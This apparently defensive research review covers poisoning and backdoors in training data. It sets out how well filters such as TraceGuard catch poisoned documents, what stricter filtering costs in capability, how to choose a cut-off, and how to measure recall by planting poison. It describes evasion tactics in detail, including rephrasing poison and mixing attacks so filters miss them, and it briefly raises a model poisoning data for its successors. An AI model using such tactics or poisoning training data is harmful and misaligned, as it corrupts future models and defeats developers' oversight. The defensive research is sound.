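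This can work because the network learns to use the mark as strong evidence for the label, which separates the marked images from the others in its internal representation. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The defence removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, which were too few to sustain that backdoor: the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

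The extra half allows for clean images that rank above some of the poison. With 250 poisoned images, the rule removes 375, so it catches all the poison as long as no more than 125 clean images (2.5% of the class) score higher than the lowest-scoring poisoned one. The defender doesn't know which class contains the poison, so the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. Even when it catches all the poison, it discards 3,750 images to remove 250 poisoned ones.

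With the correct β of 0.001%, the rule would remove 1,500 of the 100 million documents in the whole web corpus. It would catch all 1,000 poisoned documents only if at most 500 clean ones, or one in 200,000, ranked above the lowest-ranked poisoned one. Leaving fewer than 250 poisoned documents is slightly easier, because more than 750 of the 1,500 removed must be poisoned and so fewer than 750 can be clean, or about one in 133,000. The filter in the earlier example puts one clean document in 200 above its cut-off. With that filter's Gaussian scores, the 1,500 most suspicious documents would include only about 170 poisoned ones, leaving 830 in the corpus, more than three times m*.

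Rare poison also makes the ranking worse. Tran and colleagues prove that their scores separate poison from clean data if the averages of the two groups are at least σ√(6/α) apart, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of each group in any direction. This distance is about 11σ at α = 5%, but about 775σ at α = 0.001%.

The distance grows because the method finds the direction of greatest variation, and poison adds only about α times its squared distance to the variance in its own direction. At 0.001%, the poison would have to lie about 316σ from the clean data to add as much variance as σ². If it is closer, the direction of greatest variation probably reflects an ordinary difference between documents, such as language or subject, and the scores have little to do with poison. A distance of 775σ is sufficient, but data with thin tails may need less.

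Splitting the corpus into groups of similar documents might help, as splitting by class does for images. If all 1,000 poisoned documents fell into one group of 20,000, they would make up 5% of it. But the developer wouldn't know which group contained them, so the rule would have to remove 7.5% of every group, or 7.5 million documents in all.

Removing more examples cannot make up for a filter that ranks the poisoned ones poorly. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on poisoned images that look normal and have plausible labels. The method flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of image classes, it flagged no poisoned images, although picking 135 at random would have caught about 17. In the best case, it found almost half of the poisoned images.

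### Letting the filter decide how much to remove

Some filters set the removal fraction from the data. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) sorts training examples by the probability that a model gives to their labels, and puts the cut-off where this probability rises most steeply. This resembles iTrim's search for a kink in the training loss, and the paper tests the method on small datasets with up to 10% poison. Among 100 million documents, 1,000 poisoned ones would occupy only 0.001% of the curve, where a jump would be very hard to tell from noise.

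A more elaborate method comes from Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, who filter pairs of images and texts before training. They reason that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look normal, but the pairs must still push the model towards the same behaviour, so they should have something in common. TraceGuard looks for this in four steps:

1. Convert every image and text to vectors with existing models, and compute six measures of suspicion. One is whether images that resemble each other have similar texts, and another is how often a phrase recurs in the corpus.
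2. Combine the measures into five rankings, and count for each pair how many rankings place it in their top 10%.
3. Choose the most promising ranking and try removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on, up to 70%. For each fraction p, compute the contrast c, which is the average count inside the removed set minus the average count outside it. Keep the p with the highest value of p(c − 2), provided that c is at least 1.
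4. Look for an unusual phrase that many of the selected pairs share, or a sharp drop in one of the measures, and use it to revise the selection.

For example, if the top 5% has a contrast of 3.5 and the top 20% has 2.2, the values in step 3 are 0.075 and 0.04, so TraceGuard starts with the top 5%. Step 4 can then add lower-ranked pairs or drop some higher-ranked ones.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. Of the other filters, the one with the highest recall removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. If each TraceGuard result carried over to a corpus with 10,000 poisoned documents, 16 of the 19 set-ups would meet the 97.5% condition and three would miss it, even though the average is above 97.5%. With 100,000 poisoned documents, only 11 would meet the 99.75% condition.

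Li and colleagues also varied the amount of poison and compared three ways of deciding how much to remove. The first always removes 5%. The second, which they call an oracle, removes the true poisoned fraction from the top of a ranking. The third removes the amount set by TraceGuard. The table shows how often the attack still worked after training on the remaining data. Each result comes from a single training run.

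| Attack | Poison rate | Amount removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 20% | Fixed 5% | 97.60% |
| BadCLIP++ | 20% | TraceGuard's choice (20.07%) | 4.00% |
| TokenSwap | 50% | True fraction (50%) | 20.33% |
| TokenSwap | 50% | TraceGuard's choice (50%) | 4.40% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 20% | True fraction (20%) | 0.01% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 20% | TraceGuard's choice | 90.35% |

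In the first comparison, the fixed rule removed 5% of a corpus that was 20% poison, so it had to leave at least three quarters of the poison behind, however well it ranked the documents. TraceGuard removed all the poison and almost no clean documents.

The TokenSwap results show that knowing α is not enough to filter well. The oracle removed half the data and caught 50.80% of the poison, which is hardly better than removing half at random. TraceGuard also removed half but caught 92.13%, because it had revised which pairs to remove. Similarly, for BadCLIP++ at its original, much lower poison rate, removing a fixed 5% left the attack working 84.60% of the time. TraceGuard also removed 5%, but chose different pairs and reduced the success rate to 3.20%.

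TraceGuard caught all the Concept-Guided Backdoor documents when they made up 10% of the corpus, but only 3.38% of them at 20%, while the oracle stopped the attack almost completely. TraceGuard can also remove far too much clean data. When a quarter of the TokenSwap corpus was poison, it found all of it by discarding half the corpus, including a third of the clean data.

These poison rates are thousands of times higher than the 0.001% in the web example, so the results mainly help to separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the ranking. They don't indicate how well TraceGuard would find a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions. At all four rates between zero and 5% that Li and colleagues tried with BadCLIP++, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data and caught none of the poison, which is worse than removing 10% at random.

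Yet in the main comparison TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ sample, although the reported removal rates imply that only about 0.3% of that corpus was poisoned. The tests at different poisoning rates used newly sampled clean and poisoned pairs, so recall against the same attack can apparently fall from 100% to zero when the surrounding data change.

Web filters normally process almost clean corpora, but TraceGuard does not reliably identify them. It removed 5% to 10% of the data in poison-free single-source corpora, and 20% of a mixture of four sources. In the mixture, one source lost 41% of its pairs and another lost 6%, so a filter of this kind could change the make-up of a corpus as well as its size.

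### One filter for several models

Developers often train several models on the same filtered corpus, and many developers use the same public datasets. The right cut-off may differ between these models because m* depends on the model and the behaviour. Suppose an attacker has placed 10,000 documents, and one model learns the harmful behaviour from 250 while another needs 2,500. Protecting the first model requires a recall above 97.5%, while protecting the second requires a recall above 75%. With the Gaussian scores used earlier, a shared filter that protects both would discard about 9.8 million clean documents, compared with half a million for a filter that protects only the second.

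Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, call this problem learner-agnostic robust data prefiltering. They judge a filter by the worst result among the learners that will use its output. The loss from sharing one filter is how much worse each learner does, on average, than it would with a filter made for it alone.

For the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, they analyse a filter that trims the tails, followed by a set of Huber estimators. These limit the influence of large deviations, as Huber regression does, and a threshold t sets which deviations count as large. An estimator with t near zero behaves like the median, and one with a very large t behaves like the average. If α is below 2/7, the worst squared error in the set is at most of the order of

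α²σ² + (an allowance for chance that shrinks with more data) + (the largest t)²

The last term in this bound is the added loss. When α is 5% and σ is 1, the first term, which accounts for corruption, is 0.0025. If every estimator has a threshold of 0.01 or less, the last term is at most 0.0001. Adding one estimator with a threshold of 0.5 raises it to 0.25, a hundred times the corruption term, and neither more data nor less poison reduces it. Because this is an upper bound, the actual loss may be smaller. But Minchev and colleagues also construct an example where some learner can do well after suitable filtering, yet no filter protects every learner in the set.

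They then measured how much performance was lost by using one filter for all the models, testing on census records and small photographs with corruption rates of roughly 20% to 30%. For the census data, they used seven types of model, each in a robust version and a brittle one. Robust models did best with little or no filtering and brittle ones with a lot, so any single filter was a compromise. The loss was statistically significant in all the set-ups. Differences between the models affected it most, and the size of the dataset had little effect.

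Sharing a filter can still be worthwhile, because filtering a large dataset costs money. If k learners share one run, they save the cost of k − 1 runs, but their total loss from sharing is k times the average loss. With five learners and a cost of 100 per run, sharing saves 400, so it is worthwhile if the average loss is worth less than 80. The cost of filtering rises with the size of the dataset while the loss hardly does, which favours sharing for large corpora. This calculation assumes that money can offset the loss. For a developer worried about a backdoor, it may be safer to set the shared cut-off for the model with the smallest m*.

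### Poison that a filter can't rank

The condition on recall uses a single number, r, but a filter's recall differs between kinds of poison. Ranking examples by how well a model fits them can even put two kinds at opposite ends. To filter out wrong labels, Minchev and colleagues removed the examples that a model fitted worst. To filter out shortcuts, such as a coloured patch that predicts the label, they removed the examples that it fitted best, since models learn shortcuts quickly. A backdoor trigger is a kind of shortcut, so a filter that discards badly fitting documents could keep the ones that contain the trigger.

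Human reviewers have the same problem. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, asked people to pick out clean images from a poisoned set. The reviewers were good at spotting images with the wrong label, though they still missed many. When the attacker had changed an image slightly but kept its correct label, they did about as well as random selection and worse than most automated tools.

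*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar warning for text. It mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary maths exercises and tested several anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found 40%. At 40% recall, the condition with m* = 250 holds only if the data initially cont
ain fewer than 417 poisoned documents.

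The filters that developers already use for pretraining are poor at separating poison from clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) measured the share of several published poison datasets that survived such filters and compared it with the share of their clean counterparts that survived. The difference was never more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poison survived. If recall exceeds the false-positive rate by at most 6.4 points, a filter that removes 75% of the poison must also remove at least 68.6% of comparable clean text.

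The paper also scored text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies subtly wrong text for AI crawlers to collect. A widely used quality classifier kept 42.6% of it but 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. For this kind of poison, a stricter quality cut-off could increase the poisoned share of the remaining data.

Some poisoned documents can't be recognised individually. A comment that praises Boeing over Airbus is an ordinary opinion, and an attacker can copy a genuine comment word for word. If poisoned and clean documents have the same distribution of scores, recall equals the false-positive rate at every cut-off, so a filter that removes 75% of the poison also removes 75% of the clean documents. Detecting that thousands of documents make the same claim requires comparing them with each other.

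TraceGuard makes such comparisons, but an attacker who knows this can adapt. Li and colleagues varied the wording of the poisoned texts in a backdoor attack that TraceGuard had caught completely. With just two alternative phrasings, recall fell to 12.67%. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%, though results varied a lot between training runs. For two other attacks, changing the wording did not change recall.

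Several attacks in one corpus can also hide one another. In a test with 600 poisoned pairs among 100,000, divided equally among four attacks, TraceGuard's overall recall was about 70%, but it caught at least 90% of the poisoned pairs from each of three attacks and less than 1% of those from the fourth.

Finally, m*, the number of missed documents that is enough to do harm, may depend on what else the filter removes. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but when Li and colleagues removed only that poison, the attack still worked 79% of the time. When they also removed the clean pairs that TraceGuard had flagged by mistake, the attack worked 92% of the time. Each figure comes from one training run, so the increase may be chance. But clean examples that contradict the poison could plausibly weaken it, in which case a filter that discards them would lower m*.

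## What stricter filtering costs in capability

No large published study appears to have measured how much capability a model loses when its pretraining corpus is filtered for unknown poison. The closest evidence comes from filtering done for other reasons, either to improve text quality or to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. In one such experiment, removing about a tenth of the corpus hardly changed average test scores but eliminated most of the model's knowledge of one subject.

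### Filtering for quality

Quality filters help because a model with a limited training budget learns more from a good document than from spam. The best cut-off depends on that budget, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps of training.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how the best share of data to keep changes with training compute. It used a filter called BETR, which ranks documents by their similarity to questions from standard tests. Models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters trained on Nemotron-CC, a web corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, using the top 3%, 10% or 30% of the tokens, or all of them. With the best model size for each compute budget, keeping the top 3% gave the highest scores at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and keeping the top 10% did so at around 10²². The largest runs used about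 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Extrapolating from them, the paper predicts that the best share to keep at 10²³ FLOPs is 30%.

The trend was weaker on a second web corpus, where the predicted best share at 10²³ FLOPs was only 10%. If we extend the formula the paper fits to each corpus, the best share reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs on the first corpus and about 10³⁰ on the second. According to the paper, the formula may not hold this close to 100%, so these figures mainly show how uncertain the extrapolation is. On both corpora, though, the best filter became less strict as compute grew.

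In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a large enough model needs a filter. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl with 670 million to 10 billion tokens, often making many passes through the same text. On the smallest sample, they compared five common filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training predicted ordinary English text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

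The best result was a loss of 3.37, from a model with a billion parameters trained without a filter. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The paper shows how much better this was than the filtered versions only in graphs. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse without a filter than with four of the five filters, even after training on 100 billion tokens.

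Part of the unfiltered sample's advantage probably comes from having more text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them about 700 times, compared with 15 times for the unfiltered sample. Mohri and colleagues tested this by using 100 million tokens of the most strictly filtered text, and the unfiltered sample still did better. But as the sample grew, the filtered text took longer to run out and the unfiltered text took longer to catch up. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text caught up after about one pass through the sample of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion.

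For an archive of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, they estimate that training on unfiltered data would start to beat filtering with RefinedWeb, a common set of filters, at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs they cite for the largest recent training runs, so quality filters are likely to remain useful for some time. Neither study included documents written to attack a model.

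### Filtering out a dangerous subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some, so the filter removed only 4.96%.

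| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat knowledge (average of two tests) | 39.7% | 29.9% | 30.4% |
| MMLU (questions on 57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
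| Average of the four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the biothreat tests, so the strong filter removed two thirds of the score above chance. The general average fell by half a point, with the largest drop, 1.7 points, on MMLU, which includes biology and medicine. With the weaker filter, the general average rose, almost entirely because of LAMBADA. The table has one model per filter, so that rise may be due to chance or to the documents that replaced the discarded ones.

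Most of the text that the strong filter removed was probably harmless. In another version, the classifier reviewed all the flagged documents and removed only those it rated more likely than not to be on the target subject. These made up 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about one in nine of those flagged. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how much a filter's false positives affect capability, at least when they come mainly from biology and medicine.

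Filtering had little effect on most tests. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, one of the research groups involved, takes this as a sign that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That may be true of average scores, but the experiment did not measure how much capability is lost by training on fewer tokens, because the filtered models were trained twice on some of the remaining text to make up for what was removed.

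In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the filter removed documents that scored above a threshold. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the 2.9-point drop is a third of the original 8.7-point margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

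Tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge showed no significant drop at that threshold. When the filter was too strict, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the corpus they removed, so we can't compare the capability lost per document removed with that in O'Brien and colleagues' study. They also refilled the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples.

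One of their results suggests that testing a filter on sample documents is not enough. A large language model following written instructions was the best classifier on artificial examples. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model had slightly more harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the artificial ones.

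### Removing passages instead of documents

A document filter discards a whole page even if only one passage is suspicious. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

The tests covered two versions of token filtering, loss masking and removal. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

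One study used models with 521 million parameters to compare token and document filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same increase in loss on medical text, the token filter caused a smaller increase in loss on biology text than the document filter did. Both kinds of filter had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their scores on tests of other subjects did not noticeably drop.

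Removing flagged passages instead of whole documents could also keep a lot of clean text when filtering for poison. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, every one because of a single 50-token passage. Discarding the documents loses 500 million tokens, while cutting only the passages loses 25 million. Removing passages would suit planted comments, since each one sits inside a page of genuine text.

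The effect would depend on which tokens the filter finds, however. In a backdoor document, masking the response should stop the model from learning the backdoor even if the trigger stays in the text. Masking only the trigger should not prevent this, because the model still reads the trigger and learns to produce the response that follows. Replacing the trigger with a placeholder should work better, because the model would associate the response with the placeholder, which users never type. Rathi and Radford tested medical text, not backdoors, so this reasoning still needs an experiment.

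### Why the same removal fraction can cost different amounts

If a filter discards clean documents at random, the model just has less text to train on. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data, usually include a term proportional to 1/D^q, where D is the number of training tokens and q is a constant. A developer can repeat the remaining tokens to avoid training on fewer, but Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same data.

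The table applies both calculations to the earlier filter with Gaussian scores, using q = 0.3 for illustration. The last column is for a developer who has 5 trillion tokens before filtering and wants to train on 15 trillion.

| Assumed poisoned documents | Clean text discarded | Increase in the data term if the model trains on less | Passes needed if the developer repeats text |
|---|---|---|---|
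| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 4.3% | 1.3% | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 33% | 13% | 4.5 |

Randomly removing up to a tenth of the corpus therefore reduces capability only slightly, while removing a third begins to have a noticeable effect. A developer who has more text than they have the compute to train on may lose no capability, because they can replace the discarded documents with similar ones.

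A filter can remove a much larger share of the text on a rare topic than of the corpus as a whole, because it doesn't discard text at random. Suppose 20 documents in the corpus explain a rare disease. Removing 5% of the corpus at random would remove one of them on average, and the chance of losing all 20 is practically zero. Removing the 5% that looks most unusual could remove all 20, because the rare terms that make them useful also make them look unusual. Collecting more text wouldn't fix this, just as collecting more samples doesn't remove the bias from trimming an exponential distribution, since the filter would remove the new documents about the disease too.

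Such a loss can easily go unnoticed in average test scores. A subject with 10,000 documents makes up 0.01% of a corpus of 100 million, and few test questions are likely to cover it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately caused a large loss of this kind, but a poison filter that happened to flag the same documents would have the same effect.

Unusual text also includes spam and broken pages, so removing it can do less harm than removing text at random, and can even improve capability. Another experiment in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared filters that each kept 10% of the tokens but chose them differently. The average score on ten standard tests was 56.0 without a filter, 60.9 when the filter chose documents similar to questions from 39 other tests, and 52.3 when it chose documents similar to GitHub, a site for sharing computer code.

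A filter can also remove text from one kind of writer or source. Mohri and colleagues tested an English filter that discarded about 72% of the tokens. They measured the loss only on English text, so their results don't show how much worse this filter would make models for people who use other languages. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies of cultural bias in content filtering, including one in which researchers warn that efforts to make language models less toxic can marginalise minority voices.

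Poison filters could have a similar bias. If a developer trains one on examples of planted comments, it may learn to flag forum posts and informal writing in general. TraceGuard removed a far larger share of some clean sources than of others.

### How far these results apply to poison filters

If a poison filter discards up to about a tenth of the corpus and the discarded documents are varied, average scores seem unlikely to change much. If the documents are mostly about one subject or from one kind of source, the model's performance in that area could suffer severely. There is less evidence about discarding a third of the corpus to remove poison. Quality filters often discard more than that and improve the model, but they remove the least useful text, and a poison filter won't necessarily do the same.

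These experiments also used small models by current standards. Mohri and colleagues found that the same filters that helped their smallest model eventually held back the larger ones. So a developer who tests a poison filter on a small model may underestimate how much it would reduce a large model's capability, or even conclude that it would help.

Large models still need protection from poison, even if they can cope with unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order to one of their samples. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with these documents than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. But Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor at every corpus size they tested. A backdoor also has little effect on ordinary text, so a model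 with a backdoor can still have the lowest average loss.

A simple theoretical model from the same paper helps explain the difference. It treats a language model's answer to a question as a vote among similar training documents. Let p be the share of those documents that support the right answer, r the filter's recall on the ones that support a wrong answer, and f its false-positive rate on the ones that support the right answer. After filtering, the share that supports the right answer is

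p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

Filtering raises the share of correct documents if the filter's recall is greater than its false-positive rate, but the gain is small when that share is already close to 100%. For example, if 99% of the documents about the capital of France are correct, a filter with 75% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate raises their share only to 99.7%.

If a secret trigger appears only in poisoned documents, p is zero, and it remains zero after the filter removes 75% of them. However much clean text the corpus contains, none of it is similar enough to count in the vote. (In practice a model also needs enough poisoned documents to learn the behaviour, which this simple model leaves out.)

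The formula also shows how an overly strict filter could help an attacker. Suppose 90% of the documents on a rare subject are correct and the rest are poisoned. If the filter removes 98% of the correct documents because they look unusual, but only 75% of the poisoned ones because the attacker wrote them to look ordinary, the correct share falls from 90% to about 42%. The model is then more likely to give the attacker's answer, even though the filter has removed most of the poison.

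The subject filters also had an easier task than a filter for unknown poison. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from more than 15,000 labelled papers, and in tests it caught 98% of the target documents. A developer looking for unknown poison has no labelled examples to work from. Missing some documents may also matter less when the aim is to reduce knowledge of a subject, whereas a few hundred missed poison documents can leave a backdoor fully working.

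Chen and colleagues could plot harmful knowledge against useful knowledge at each threshold and choose the best compromise. A developer facing unknown poison can measure the loss of useful knowledge the same way, but has no test of how much protection each threshold provides.

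## Setting the number and checking it

A developer can partly test how well a filter protects a model by planting poison of their own, but first needs a number to test against. No published standard prescribes how to choose it. The following order of work combines ordinary decision analysis with the results on poisoning:

1. Name the harm, and estimate the smallest number of poisoned documents that causes it.
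2. Estimate how many poisoned documents could come from each source.
3. Give rough probabilities to several possible totals.
4. Compare filters by their expected loss and by their worst regret.
5. Measure the recall of the filter.
6. Record the assumption and the reasons for it.

### From a named harm to a range of totals

The developer specifies the harm first because the smallest harmful number of poisoned documents, m*, depends on it. A backdoor that produces gibberish took 250 documents, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor that runs commands never worked with that many. A developer worried about several harms needs an estimate of m* for each, and the filter has to satisfy the most demanding one.

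The list of sources can be long. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text from Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler, partner organisations, private datasets, users of products such as ChatGPT, other AI models and hired professionals. The crawled data go back to about March 2013, so an attacker may have had years to place documents.

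Text written by AI models needs its own estimate of the poisoning fraction, because the limit on poisoning is how much generated text the developer uses, not how many web pages an attacker can reach. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers whether that model could poison the data it writes for its successors.

The probabilities in step 3 have little evidence behind them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher working alone put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic, discussing government use of its models, writes that it has seen no successful example of an adversary planting a backdoor. A well-made backdoor could go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases doesn't establish that backdoors are rare.

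Only part of the range affects the choice between two filters. A filter with recall r fails once the corpus contains m*/(1 − r) poisoned documents. If m* is 250, a filter with 90% recall fails at 2,500 poisoned documents and one with 99% recall fails at 25,000. Both filters work below 2,500 and both fail at 25,000 or more, so the developer only has to judge how likely the total is to fall in between.

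Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. An attacker facing a filter with 99.9% recall would have to place about 250,000 documents, which is still only 0.0003% of the corpus. They conclude that filters need extraordinary accuracy. But the small percentage makes the attack look easier than it is. If about 4% of comments on suitable pages reach the corpus, as in the earlier estimate, the attacker would have to post more than six million comments.

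### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer assigns a probability of 0.90 to a corpus containing no poisoned documents, 0.08 to it containing 1,000 and 0.02 to it containing 10,000. If 250 or more poisoned documents remain after filtering, the backdoor works and causes a loss of 100. A moderate filter has 90% recall and a strict filter has 99%, but they also reduce capability, which causes losses of 0.2 and 2 respectively.

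If 1,000 documents are poisoned, the moderate filter leaves 100, which is harmless, and the strict filter leaves 10. If 10,000 are poisoned, the moderate filter leaves 1,000, which is harmful, and the strict filter leaves 100. Regret here means how much more a choice loses than the best choice for the same number of poisoned documents.

| Choice | Loss if 0 poisoned | Loss if 1,000 | Loss if 10,000 | Expected loss | Worst regret |
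|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 99.8 |
| Moderate filter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100.2 | 2.2 | 98.2 |
| Strict filter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

The strict filter has a slightly lower expected loss than the moderate filter. If p is the probability of 10,000 poisoned documents, the moderate filter's expected loss is 0.2 + 100p, which equals the strict filter's loss of 2 when p is 1.8%. The developer assumed 2%, and nobody can reliably tell 1.5% from 2% for an event like this. So the calculation clearly rules out using no filter, but gives little reason to prefer the strict filter to the moderate one.

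The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss from a working backdoor were 1,000 instead of 100, the strict filter would be better whenever p exceeded 0.18%.

An error in m* can do more damage than an error in the probabilities. If 100 surviving documents were enough for an attack to succeed, the moderate filter would fail against both 1,000 and 10,000 poisoned documents. Its expected loss would be 10.2, slightly higher than with no filter. The strict filter's expected loss would be 4.0, because it would fail against 10,000.

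Minimising the worst regret gives a clearer answer and doesn't require probabilities. The strict filter's worst regret is 2, which occurs when the corpus is clean. The moderate filter's is 98.2, so the strict filter is the choice under this rule. Choosing it amounts to assuming that the corpus contains fewer than 25,000 poisoned documents.

### When each rule is defensible

Minimizing expected loss is a sensible rule when the probabilities have some basis and the developer could recover from the harm, for example by withdrawing the model and retraining it. It is also defensible with very rough probabilities if the same filter has the lowest expected loss across the whole plausible range. That condition fails in the invented case, where a change from 2% to 1.5% reverses the choice.

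Minimizing the worst regret is easier to defend when the probabilities are mostly guesswork and the harm would be severe or permanent. But the answer depends on which possibilities the developer lists, and even a very unlikely one can change it.

Suppose the developer adds 100,000 poisoned documents to the list of possible totals, and also considers a third filter that has 99.9% recall and adds 20 to the loss. With 100,000 poisoned documents, the strict filter would leave 1,000 and the loss would be 102, while the new filter would leave 100 and the loss would be 20. The strict filter's worst regret is now 82 and the new filter's is 20, so the rule selects the new filter. But under the original probabilities, using no filter has an expected loss of 10, so the developer would be accepting a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10.

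A developer who minimises worst regret therefore has to justify the highest total on the list, and the best basis for doing so is the estimates for each source. A reasonable compromise is to eliminate the clearly bad options by expected loss, then use worst regret to choose among those whose expected losses are too close to separate.

### Planting poison to measure recall

In the invented case, the recall of each filter is given. A developer can measure a real filter's recall by writing poisoned documents, adding them to a copy of the corpus, running the filter and counting how many of them get through.

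If the filter catches all n planted documents, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A filter with a miss rate of x catches all n with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nx), which drops to 5% when nx is about 3. If m* is 250 and there are 10,000 poisoned documents, a recall of 97.5% is enough. Showing that recall is at least that high takes 3/0.025 = 120 planted documents, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 300.

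A test that allows no misses will reject many good filters. A filter with a true recall of 99% has only a 30% chance of catching all 120 planted documents. With 1,000 planted documents, the developer can allow up to 16 misses and still conclude that recall is at least 97.5%. A filter with 99% recall would then pass about 97% of the time.

The developer should label the planted documents and keep the copy of the data that contains them out of training, because about a hundred left in by mistake could come close to m*. The developer should also plant them as web pages, before text extraction, so that the test covers every step real poison would go through.

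The result applies only to the kinds of poison planted. If all 120 documents come from one template, they are closer to one test than to 120, and each additional kind of poison needs its own 120 documents. The developer should then use the lowest recall rather than the average. With 10,000 poisoned documents, 160 would remain at TraceGuard's average recall of 98.4%, but 1,000 would remain at 90.0%, the lowest recall that Li and colleagues report.

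The planted kinds of poison should differ in method as well as wording. Hu and colleagues describe poison that states as a fact which command goes with the trigger, without showing an agent running it. A filter might miss this if its designers had only seen examples of the behaviour itself.

A real attacker may also have tried different documents against the filter. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research agenda, proposes a way to test defences against such an attacker. The defenders freeze their methods, and a separate team looks for an attack that gets past them. If the team fails, it gets more power, such as being allowed to insert more poison or test against the frozen defences. Once an attack succeeds, the defenders freeze that attack and improve their methods. Recall against the latest successful attacks is a better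 guide to how the filter would do against a real attacker than recall against attacks its designers had in mind.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend planted samples for another reason. Someone inside the company could weaken the filter or replace it with a worse one, and a sudden failure to catch known poison would reveal this. Repeating the same test after every update would also detect accidental faults.

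### Using a few verified examples

Planted poison may not resemble what an attacker wrote. If an investigator has confirmed even a few real poisoned samples, a filter can search for others like them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images, using two confirmed poisoned images and 20 confirmed clean ones, two from each class.

SAGE converts each image to a vector with a network trained on a separate dataset. It then gives every unverified image i the score

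Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i, j))·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i, j))

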